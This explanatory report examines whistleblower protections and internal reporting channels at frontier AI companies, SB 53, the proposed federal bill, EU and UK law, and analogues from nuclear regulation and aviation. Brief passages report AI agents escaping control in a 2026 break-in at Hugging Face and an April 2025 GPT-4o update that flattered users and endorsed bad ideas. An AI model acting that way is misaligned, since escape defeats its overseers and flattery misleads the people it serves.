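When the institute asked which concerns each policy explicitly covers, OpenAI didn't select misleading statements about AI to regulators, evaluators or the public. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company misleads in this way by misstating its test results. An OpenAI employee who saw this happen could still report it as misconduct if the statement broke a law or a company policy, or raise it as a general safety concern, but would first have to work out which category applied.

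The scores also contain some mistakes. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes how the compliance team can reply to an anonymous reporter through the hotline. It got full marks for prompt acknowledgement, although its deadlines don't cover safety concerns. Errors like these make the gap between 5.4 and 5.7 meaningless. The gap between those companies and xAI probably reflects a real difference, since xAI told the institute that it had no deadlines and no explicit list of forbidden kinds of retaliation.

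AIWI assessed the 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and made thirteen recommendations. It had help from six reviewers, two of them from the German whistleblower organisation that hosts AIWI. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly meets eight of the recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI says it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not have prompted all of these changes.

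OpenAI's process still has serious gaps. It offers no appeal to employees who disagree with the outcome, and doesn't promise the monthly updates that California law requires for some reports. OpenAI also doesn't say whether an employee could enforce the ban on retaliation in court. AIWI warns that a company's promises usually create no legal rights unless the company explicitly says they do, and that standard at-will terms can override them. It advises people to see an independent lawyer before they escalate anything serious. The researcher with ten days has little time for this, but a few hours with a lawyer could prevent a damaging mistake about which documents to keep.

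### Whether staff trust the channels

Much less evidence shows whether employees know about these policies and trust them. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors, and found that many didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page, quotes one person who felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider said managers automatically learned which employees had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. If so, people at that company had a reason to avoid it.

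AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or surveyed. Its most striking result is that every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch repeat this result in their opinion piece *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, without saying how many people responded. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are also more likely than their colleagues to have had a bad experience, or to expect one.

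In its 2025 post *Call on AI companies*, AIWI wrote that conversations with individuals had given it an "okay" impression of at least one unnamed company's system for raising concerns. But it argued that neither employees nor outsiders could really know how well any of the companies' systems worked.

AIWI's new survey, designed with Coventry University, may provide better figures. AIWI is asking staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they have had, what stopped them from speaking up and which channels they would use. Respondents are anonymous, so AIWI includes questions about trivial details that only an insider would know, to catch impostors. It won't rank the companies, which should make people more willing to answer but will make the results less useful to someone choosing between two job offers.

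The companies could settle much of this by anonymously asking all their staff whether they know how to report a safety concern and whether they expect to suffer for it. The Future of Life Institute suggests that companies aim for at least 70% of staff to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No frontier AI company has published such a figure.

### Objections that changed a release

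Google's launch of the chatbot Bard in March 2023 is perhaps the best-documented case of an internal objection affecting a release. The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. People who spoke to the newspaper said the reviewers' director removed their recommendation and played down the risks before passing the assessment on. The director said she had corrected mistakes in the assessment and listed further risks. Google still launched Bard, but only as a limited experiment, and said it limited the launch because of these debates.

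This was a partial success at most. The reviewers wanted Google to hold Bard back, and the evidence that they changed anything is Google's own statement, made while it was under criticism for rushing. Google also had good commercial reasons to start small.

OpenAI provides a clearer example of a warning that failed. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers had said the new version felt slightly off, but ordinary users who tried it had liked it. The update flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, and within days OpenAI began to withdraw it. The company then admitted that it had made the wrong decision, and promised to let concerns like the testers' block a launch in future even when the metrics were good.

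Outsiders learned about those testers only because the release went wrong and OpenAI had to explain why. If OpenAI had listened to them, it would have released a better update a few weeks later, and nobody would have written about it. Outsiders usually can't see a delay, let alone its cause, because companies rarely announce release dates far in advance. The employee who caused the delay has signed a confidentiality agreement and has no grievance to publicise, and the company has little wish to reveal that it nearly released something dangerous.

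Many successful objections never go through a formal channel. One Anthropic employee has said that if he suspected a breach of the safety framework, he would post in whichever chat channel seemed most appropriate, and that people occasionally do this. A short argument in a chat channel that leads someone to run another test is probably the best outcome for everyone, but it leaves no case file.

Public collections of cases are bound to look bleak, because someone whose company quietly fixes the problem has no reason to go outside. Among its *Publications*, AIWI lists a database it compiled with the charity Blueprint for Free Speech, which covers 22 cases, six with named whistleblowers. In all six, the person tried internal channels before going outside, and the company changed something afterwards. In Gebru's case, AIWI credits the dispute with contributing to Google's responsible AI unit.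 The database doesn't show that internal channels never work. But a company that has never published a success can't expect people to assume it has had many.

Companies could publish figures on how they handle internal concerns without revealing secrets. In an invented example, a frontier AI company reports that in one year it received fourteen internal objections to planned releases, ran more tests after six of them, delayed two releases and overruled the rest. AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, but none of the AI companies it tracks does so regularly.

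A count of zero reports may mean that a company has no problems, or that its employees are afraid to mention them. AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports tended to pay fewer and smaller government fines and to face less costly lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the reports were the reason, since well-run firms may encourage more of them. But if an AI company published its count, a high number would probably be a better sign than zero.

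## What whistleblower laws protect

A company that punishes an employee for raising a concern has usually violated only its own policy, unless a statute makes the report a protected disclosure. Most such statutes in the US cover reports of lawbreaking, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal, so reporting it may not be protected.

Bullock and Arnold use Napster, a music-sharing service launched in 1999, to show how slowly the law can catch up with technology. At first nobody knew whether Napster was legal. By the time the courts had settled that, new services had appeared with slightly different technology. Lower courts found those services legal, but the Supreme Court reversed them in 2005. In the meantime, an employee with doubts about such a service could only guess whether it was breaking the law. AI is changing faster than file sharing did, and legislators have written few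 rules for it.

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) explains that other US laws don't fill the gap. Congress has passed whistleblower laws for industries such as aviation, nuclear power and mining, but not for AI. Forty-four states restrict dismissals that violate "public policy", but courts have required the worker to name a specific statute that the employer broke. Federal government employees are protected when they report a danger to public safety, even if it is legal. So federal law would protect a government employee who reported such a danger after testing an AI model, but not someone who reported it after running the same tests at OpenAI.

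### California's SB 53

California, where most of the American companies are based, has done the most to change this. Its *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, imposes new duties on frontier AI companies and lets employees report breaches. It also lets some employees report a catastrophic danger even when the company has broken no law.

The law applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so employees may find it hard to check whether the law applies to their employer. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing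 threshold, and only OpenAI as a large developer. The law almost certainly covers more companies now.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within fifteen days. It also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee, whatever their job, who reports a breach of these duties to a government agency or a superior.

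This lets employees report much more, because a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. It also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. An employee can show that a company released a model without a test its framework requires, but would struggle to show that it failed to "strongly consider" a pause, which is all Anthropic's policy now promises in some cases. Companies can also change their frameworks, and have thirty days to publish a material change and the reason for it. A company could therefore drop a required test today, release the model in ten days, and publish the change and its reason almost three weeks after the release.

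Fewer people have the right to report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 gives this right only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model escaping control and injuring people, and a theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property. LawAI points out that a broad reading of the definition would include everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might include only part of the safety team. Companies must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year. Someone who receives a personal notice has some evidence that the company considers them covered.

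The danger must also be large. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in the value of shares. And it must involve a model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
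- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe in the danger, but it's hard to have reasonable cause to believe that the harm will exceed a set number of deaths or dollars. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't count, and hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not either. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether an employee who had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could safely have warned the government. The agents' escape would fit the list in SB 53, but the employee would also have needed grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

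The researcher with the unfinished tests found that the model helped someone plan a cyberattack, but SB 53 covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. LawAI concludes that the law excludes attacks directed by a person, however destructive. The researcher might do better to rely on the company's framework, if it requires a test with the final safeguards before release. But SB 53 protects reports that a company "has violated" its duties, and on Monday the company hasn't released anything. A court might read that wording broadly, or find that the company had already violated an earlier step in its framework. Still, the researcher's legal position would be clearest after the release, when a report could no longer prevent it.

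SB 53 excludes dangers from the federal government's lawful activity. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that lawful government activity can be lethal, as the atomic bomb tests in Nevada were. The exclusion could affect employees whose company supplies models to the military.

The law also leaves out contractors. An earlier version of the bill covered them, according to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the bill's protections. The omission is serious because, as LawAI notes, companies often use contractors to evaluate models and to search for ways around the models' safeguards.

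### Reporting and remedies under SB 53

A covered employee can report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. LawAI notes that the statute doesn't define "federal authority", which may not include members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, isn't on the list, but employees can still report lawbreaking to it under the older law.

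SB 53 doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist or the public about a danger, even an imminent one. A company can't use a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report to the attorney general, but it can still use a confidentiality agreement to stop them from giving the same information to a newspaper.

Large developers must provide a "reasonable" internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. They must give the person who reported a monthly update. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and their responses with directors and officers, except anyone the report accuses. The quarterly rule makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint, but the law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. If the researcher reported on Monday, the first monthly update could come about three weeks after the release, and the directors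 might not see the report for almost two months after that.

SB 53 sets a lower standard for using this process than for protection from retaliation. An employee may report internally in good faith, but the law forbids retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause for the belief they reported. Someone whose worry was sincere but unreasonable could therefore use the process correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. LawAI adds that nothing explicitly forbids a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report.

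The remedies are stronger. An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This would help settle disputes like those over OpenAI's dismissals, because the company would probably have to show how it had treated people who committed the same breach but had never raised concerns.

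A court can also order the company to undo or stop the retaliation while the case continues. It must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak without such an order. The order stays in force during an appeal. Researchers on work visas need this protection most, because compensation two years later comes too late for someone who had to leave the country within sixty days of losing their job.

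The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of annual sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and most frontier AI companies earn far more. A lawsuit, in which an employee can claim damages and legal fees, is more likely to deter a company. SB 53 sets a higher maximum of $1 million for breaches of the duties themselves, such as failing to follow a framework, but only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

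### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) would cover more people and more dangers than SB 53. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, including Grassley, introduced it on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Congress has used the same phrase for federal employees for decades, so courts already have experience with it.

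The bill also covers security weaknesses that could let a foreign government or someone else steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about OpenAI's security roughly fits this description, though OpenAI could still have argued that it dismissed him for sharing a document. People could report to a superior, the US attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. No contract could waive these rights, and a company couldn't force a dispute over them into private arbitration.

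Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses. They worry most about a condition new to federal whistleblower law, which requires the employee to report that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. A company could point to almost any response and argue that the employee has no protection. Gitau and colleagues are right that Congress should remove the condition. It is reasonable to ask whether the company had already dealt with the problem, but a company that is fixing a danger has no good reason to punish the person who reported it.

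They also object that the bill covers breaches of federal law but not of state AI laws. States currently impose most of the relevant duties. An employee who told California's attorney general that a company had broken its framework would therefore have to rely on California law, which Congress might weaken. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress suspended the duties in SB 53 without replacing them, employees would have far fewer violations to report.

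The bill offers reinstatement, damages and double back pay but doesn't mention equity, and courts have disagreed about whether lost shares count as pay. Suppose the researcher with the $4 million grant also earns $300,000 a year and wins in court a year after being dismissed. Double back pay on the salary alone would be $600,000. Another $1 million in shares would have vested during that year, and if the court counted them too, double back pay would be $2.6 million. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to include equity explicitly. Otherwise, the employees with the most shares, who are often the most senior, would risk the most.

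Gitau and colleagues would also fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They would count withdrawing an employee's visa sponsorship as retaliation, and let the employee stay and work in the US while a complaint is pending. That protection seems more useful to a researcher on an H-1B visa than a larger payout at the end of the case.

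None of this was law at the start of December 2026. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a bill tracker last updated in June, shows no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee the day it was introduced. Twenty-two groups have written to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the whistleblower bill's best chance of a vote. The House passed the defence bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers on 8 December.

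### New York, the European Union and the UK

New York's general whistleblower law already does some of what the federal bill would do. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that a significant danger to one person can be enough. From 1 January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the general law will protect people working in New York who report breaches. Illinois has passed a similar act, SB 315, and its general whistleblower law also protects reports of lawbreaking to the authorities. But most staff at frontier AI companies work in California, and another state's employment law usually won't help them.

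The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, volunteers, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, which LawAI thinks could deter people around San Francisco from reporting, because both members of a couple there often work in AI.

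The directive doesn't cover dangers that break no law. But the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents, so many dangerous practices would also be breaches. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised the office on the tool, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel devoted to AI. A researcher in San Francisco can use it, but would probably still depend on American law if fired.

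The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. An employee who has reported to the authorities can go public if they take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. An employee can go public immediately with reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success. A researcher in Paris who had ten days until an unlawful and dangerous release could have a good case for going straight to a newspaper. SB 53 would not protect a researcher in San Francisco who did so with the same evidence.

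UK law matters mainly to Google DeepMind's staff in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers, including some contractors, who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger isn't illegal. Workers can tell their employer or a regulator named by the government fairly freely, but the conditions for telling a journalist are stricter. The worker must generally believe that the information is substantially true, must not be seeking personal gain, and must have acted reasonably in the circumstances. In most cases they must also have told their employer or a regulator first, or have had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. A contract can't remove these rights, so a non-disparagement agreement couldn't prevent a protected disclosure.

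### Three disclosures

Legal protection depends heavily on who speaks, what they report and whom they tell, as three examples show. For the EU and the UK, the table assumes that the evaluator tells the responsible local authority instead of a state attorney general.

| Disclosure | California | Federal bill | New York | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety evaluator tells the state attorney general that a release broke the company's published framework | Protected | Probably not | Protected if the breach is illegal or a serious danger | Protected if the release also broke the AI Act | Protected if it broke a legal duty or endangered someone |
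| A model-training researcher tells a journalist that the company is reckless | No | No | No | Only with evidence of a breach, under strict conditions | Only with evidence, under strict conditions |
| A contractor tells the board that security is weak | Probably not | Probably protected | Protected if the weakness is illegal or a serious danger | Protected if it breaches the AI Act | Protected if it breaches a legal duty or endangers someone, and the contractor counts as a worker |

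California law protects the evaluator only if the company is a large developer and employs them directly. Researchers at independent organisations often test models under an agreement with the company, sometimes without payment. If they discovered that the company had published only its better results and said so, it could retaliate by ending their access or their organisation's, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. That would be a small change to the federal bill, and it would protect some of the people best able to notice misleading test results.

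The model-training researcher has the weakest position, although "reckless" may be a fair description. Even in the EU and the UK, the researcher would have to give the journalist evidence of something the law covers, not just an opinion about the company's attitude. In California, the researcher could take the underlying facts to the attorney general, but would have to identify a breach of the law unless a court accepted that the researcher was a covered employee.

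The contractor would benefit most from the federal bill, which covers contractors and reports about security. But it protects internal reports only if they go to a superior or to an employee with the power to investigate or stop the misconduct. A director who doesn't work for the company may be neither, so a cautious contractor would also send the report to the head of security. LawAI thinks a contractor in California who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, though few people would want to risk their career on that argument.

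### Trade secrets, bad faith and expertise

Companies object that whistleblowers could reveal trade secrets, but Wilson and colleagues reply that employees often don't need to reveal any. For example, the finding that a model can help someone build a weapon may not be a trade secret, even though the method used to train the model may be. If a secret is needed as evidence, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people give it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. In California, employees' reports under SB 53 are also exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before passing them on.

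This mostly answers the objection to confidential reports, but the trade secrets exemption only covers people who report a suspected violation of law. Someone who revealed a secret while reporting a danger that was legal might still face a lawsuit, even if the whistleblower law prevented the company from dismissing them. Congress could extend the exemption to the dangers covered by the AI bill. The objection is much stronger against public disclosures, because the law can't undo the disclosure once competitors have read about a training method in a newspaper.

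A law could also attract people with grudges. An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work might report a danger in the hope of becoming harder to dismiss. Requiring a reasonable belief excludes the worst cases, and a company that recorded the poor work before the report should be able to defend itself. Gitau and colleagues would presume retaliation whenever a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, an idea they borrow from another California law. This would make the tactic more tempting. The presumption is probably still worth having, because it would help honest employees who can't see the company's internal messages, and the company could rebut it with its earlier records.

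These laws otherwise require little of companies. Bullock and Arnold point out that a company can comply with the federal bill just by not retaliating. Even some people who generally prefer light regulation, such as the investor Martin Casado and the policy writer Dean Ball, have responded favourably to AI whistleblower bills.

A harder objection to answer is that government agencies lack the knowledge to judge the reports and the power to act on them. A prosecutor who receives test results may have nobody in the office who can interpret them. LawAI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course, and that no federal agency has established authority over these risks. SB 53 was supposed to protect warnings about dangers that are catastrophic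 but legal, yet the attorney general may be able to do little with such a warning except forward it to the governor, the legislature or a federal agency.

LawAI proposes that the state give both offices access to specialists and have them work closely together. That would help an official understand a report, but the official would also need the power to delay a release, or at least to demand the company's evidence beforehand. Without such a power, an employee could face a dispute with their employer over a warning that nobody can act on. Confidential reports would still have some value, because the attorney general's office could notice when two employees who have never met report the same problem.

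### Using the laws

The best-known attempt by AI employees to use US whistleblower law is still the 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. The complaint has had no publicly known result. According to Wilson and colleagues, it also claimed that OpenAI had defrauded investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Under that theory, an employee of a company that had made no such commitments would have no violation to report.

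Securities law has become more important since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor or the government. It could cover an employee who believed that Anthropic had misled investors about the results of a safety test. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the act can also protect employees of a listed company's contractors, so it might cover some outside evaluators. But a company that tells investors frankly that its models could cause a catastrophe hasn't defrauded them, and the act doesn't protect an employee who objects only that the risk is intolerable.

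From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the employee reports the office has reviewed under SB 53. The public can't request the employee reports themselves, so these summaries may be the only official evidence of whether staff at frontier AI companies are using the law.

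## What other high-risk industries show about speaking up

California's whistleblower law for AI developers is less than a year old, so most of the evidence on whether speaking up works, and how much it harms the people who do it, comes from other industries. The best statistics are about corporate fraud. Nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight have produced less data, but their engineers are more like the researcher with the unfinished tests, because they often have to object before anything has gone wrong.

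### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and dropped foreign companies, companies with less than $750 million in assets, suits that judges dismissed and suits that settled for less than $3 million. Then they read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first brought the alleged fraud to light, and credited only that source. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower.

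Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The true share for employees may be higher, since some of them probably tipped off journalists and regulators who never disclosed it. Still, outsiders exposed most of these frauds, and they could use published accounts, share prices and customers' complaints. Outsiders have little similar evidence to examine before an AI company releases a model.

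The employees who spoke up often suffered for it. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Of those who were named, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. These are the employees' own allegations, and they come from only about twenty cases. Still, Dyck and colleagues found that many said they wouldn't do it again.

Financial rewards seem to make a large difference to whether employees report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such fraud is common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, against 14% in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. An earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales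 (2007), found that these rewards helped to uncover fraud without increasing frivolous suits. The 2009 version found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for employees had any effect, though its data ended only two years after Congress passed the act in 2002.

Rewards would be harder to arrange for AI, because a dangerous release doesn't usually leave stolen money for the government to recover and share. If California paid a whistleblower 15% to 30% of the largest fine under SB 53, which is $1 million, the reward would be $150,000 to $300,000. That is far less than the $2.5 million in unvested shares that the researcher with the $4 million grant would lose by leaving. A percentage also pays more when the violation is bigger, which could tempt people to wait before reporting, and it pays nothing for reporting a danger that breaks no law. A fixed payment for useful safety information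 might work better, although an official would have to judge what was useful.

Research on internal reports is more encouraging, but harder to interpret. AIWI cites Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), a study of nearly two million reports, as evidence that more reports are associated with fewer fines. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the data came from NAVEX. Anthropic uses the same provider for its anonymous reports. Stubben and Welch counted a system as active when more employees used it and gave more detail, and when managers followed up more often.

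They also found, in a passage quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*, that firms with weak governance, weak internal controls or rapid growth used their reporting systems less. This fits the suspicion that well-run firms simply attract more reports. It is also a reason to doubt that few hotline reports at a frontier AI company mean few problems, since all of these companies are growing very fast.

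### A duty to answer at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has a formal procedure for staff who think the agency has got something wrong. It covers technical, legal and policy disagreements, and nobody has to allege misconduct. An employee can file a "non-concurrence" against a draft decision, or a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. The 2023 directive from the NRC (2023) sets out how the second procedure works:

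1. The employee normally talks to a supervisor first, then submits a form that explains the objection, what could happen if the agency ignores it, and what it should do instead. The employee can also suggest people to review it.
2. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days and may spend another 10 trying to settle the matter informally.
3. Within 10 more, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from the employee's list. The chair can't be the employee's boss or the boss's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped to form the position in dispute.
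4. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports within 75 business days. It isn't supposed to consider the employee's qualifications or motives.
5. A senior manager has 30 business days to issue a written decision with reasons. The manager is free to reject the panel's advice.
6. An employee who disagrees can appeal to the agency's top official or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

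The steps before the appeal add up to 135 business days, or more than six months. The employee still has to carry out work that follows from the decision, so the procedure gives no right to refuse it. But they can ask the agency to publish the file when the case closes.

Panels sometimes side with the dissenter. In 2018, one reviewed an objection to how the NRC had handled radioactive waste shipments from a nuclear plant in Washington state. In the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report*, the panel wrote that it "could not understand the rationale" for accepting part of the plant's own review, and upheld the employee on that point. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, written by a critic of the agency, objects that employees can nominate only one panel member, so people sympathetic to them won't form a majority. That limit seems reasonable,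 because managers could easily dismiss a report by a panel the dissenter had chosen.

The most useful feature is that a manager who overrules an engineer has to sign an explanation that the engineer, and perhaps the public, will read. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, describes a similar rule at the US Food and Drug Administration, where officials who go against a recommendation must write a memo saying why. Harrison also found wide agreement at the NRC that it should keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is a rather low standard, since few people would risk their careers to raise a concern if the answer were always no.

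Many of those who used the procedures thought that doing so had hurt them. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a 2013 survey of staff who had filed non-concurrences. In it, 75% said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views. Very few people had used the process, so the percentages are unreliable. A later study, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), stresses that the survey results reflect what people believed had happened. In 2010, the agency's inspector general had confirmed that several employees' ratings fell right after they objected, but couldn't show that the objections were the reason.

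In the same study, about a third of all staff in 2015 thought using the procedures hurt people's careers, yet 62% said they would be willing to use them. The share who felt safe speaking up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. Without such figures from frontier AI companies, nobody can say whether employees there are more or less afraid to speak up than the agency's staff.

The NRC's procedure was also far too slow for a decision due in days. In March 2026 the agency cut its target for differing professional opinions from 135 business days to 11–21, and its target for non-concurrences to 11–15, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish, and two trial cases averaged 7.5 business days. Congress and the president had pressed the agency to work faster. Its operations chief, Mike King,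 said staff had sometimes spent years on issues that weren't very important, though they used the procedures only about ten times a year.

The agency now ranks objections by their importance for safety and spends more effort on the important ones. Former NRC leaders recommended something similar in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). Spending less time on minor complaints makes sense, but managers and dissenters often disagree about how dangerous something is, so whoever ranks the objections may settle the dispute before a reviewer has studied it.

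The new timetable shows that an independent review can roughly fit a commercial schedule. If the researcher with the unfinished tests filed an objection on Monday, a review that met the 11-day target would still give its answer about a week after the release. The company would have to hold the release until the reviewers had finished, or give them five working days. At present the researcher couldn't count on either. OpenAI, for example, promises to say when it has finished reviewing a safety concern, but not what it decided, and the employee has no say in who reviews it.

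### Aviation's limited immunity

Pilots have a different reason to keep quiet, because the person who knows most about a near miss often caused it and could lose their licence by reporting it. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a confidential reporting programme to deal with this. It soon handed the reports to NASA, the space agency, recognising that people wouldn't trust a programme run by the regulator that punished them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains.

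The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles accounts of what went wrong from pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers or anyone else. NASA first checks whether a report involves a crime or an accident, and passes those that do to the authorities with the names still on them. For all other reports, it stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts then remove any other details that could identify someone. If a hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others after removing the names.

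The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern a crime or an accident. If it learns of a violation in some other way, the FAA can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the pilot can show NASA's receipt for the report and meets the other conditions. The violation must have been accidental, and the pilot must have reported it within ten days of committing it or learning of it. It mustn't have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA mustn't have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

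This has persuaded many people to report. NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has had over 2.3 million in total, according to the programme's newsletter, *CALLBACK*. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody's confidentiality had ever been breached under NASA's management. NASA doesn't verify the reports, according to *ASRS Database Online*, and it can't order anyone to fix anything. The number of reports therefore shows that people trust the programme, but not how many accidents it has prevented.

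AI has nothing quite like this. Companies report serious incidents to California, and the EU's AI Office takes reports from individuals, but the AI Office also supervises the companies. That may suit someone who wants the authorities to act against an employer, but it is less suitable for an engineer who misconfigured a test, let an agent reach the open internet for an hour and wants other companies to avoid the same mistake. A neutral body could collect such reports from every company, as NASA does in aviation, and the independent organisation in the Right to Warn letter could take on the job. AI companies could forward their internal reports to it, as airlines and other organisations can with NASA, so that each employee wouldn't have to break a confidentiality agreement.

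Two differences would limit what such a body could do. The FAA's waiver protects pilots from the regulator, whereas AI employees mostly fear their employer, which could still dismiss someone it identified. Removing names would also protect AI employees less than it protects pilots, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Thousands of similar flights take off every day, so a near miss reported without a date or flight number could have happened to almost any pilot.

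### The night before Challenger

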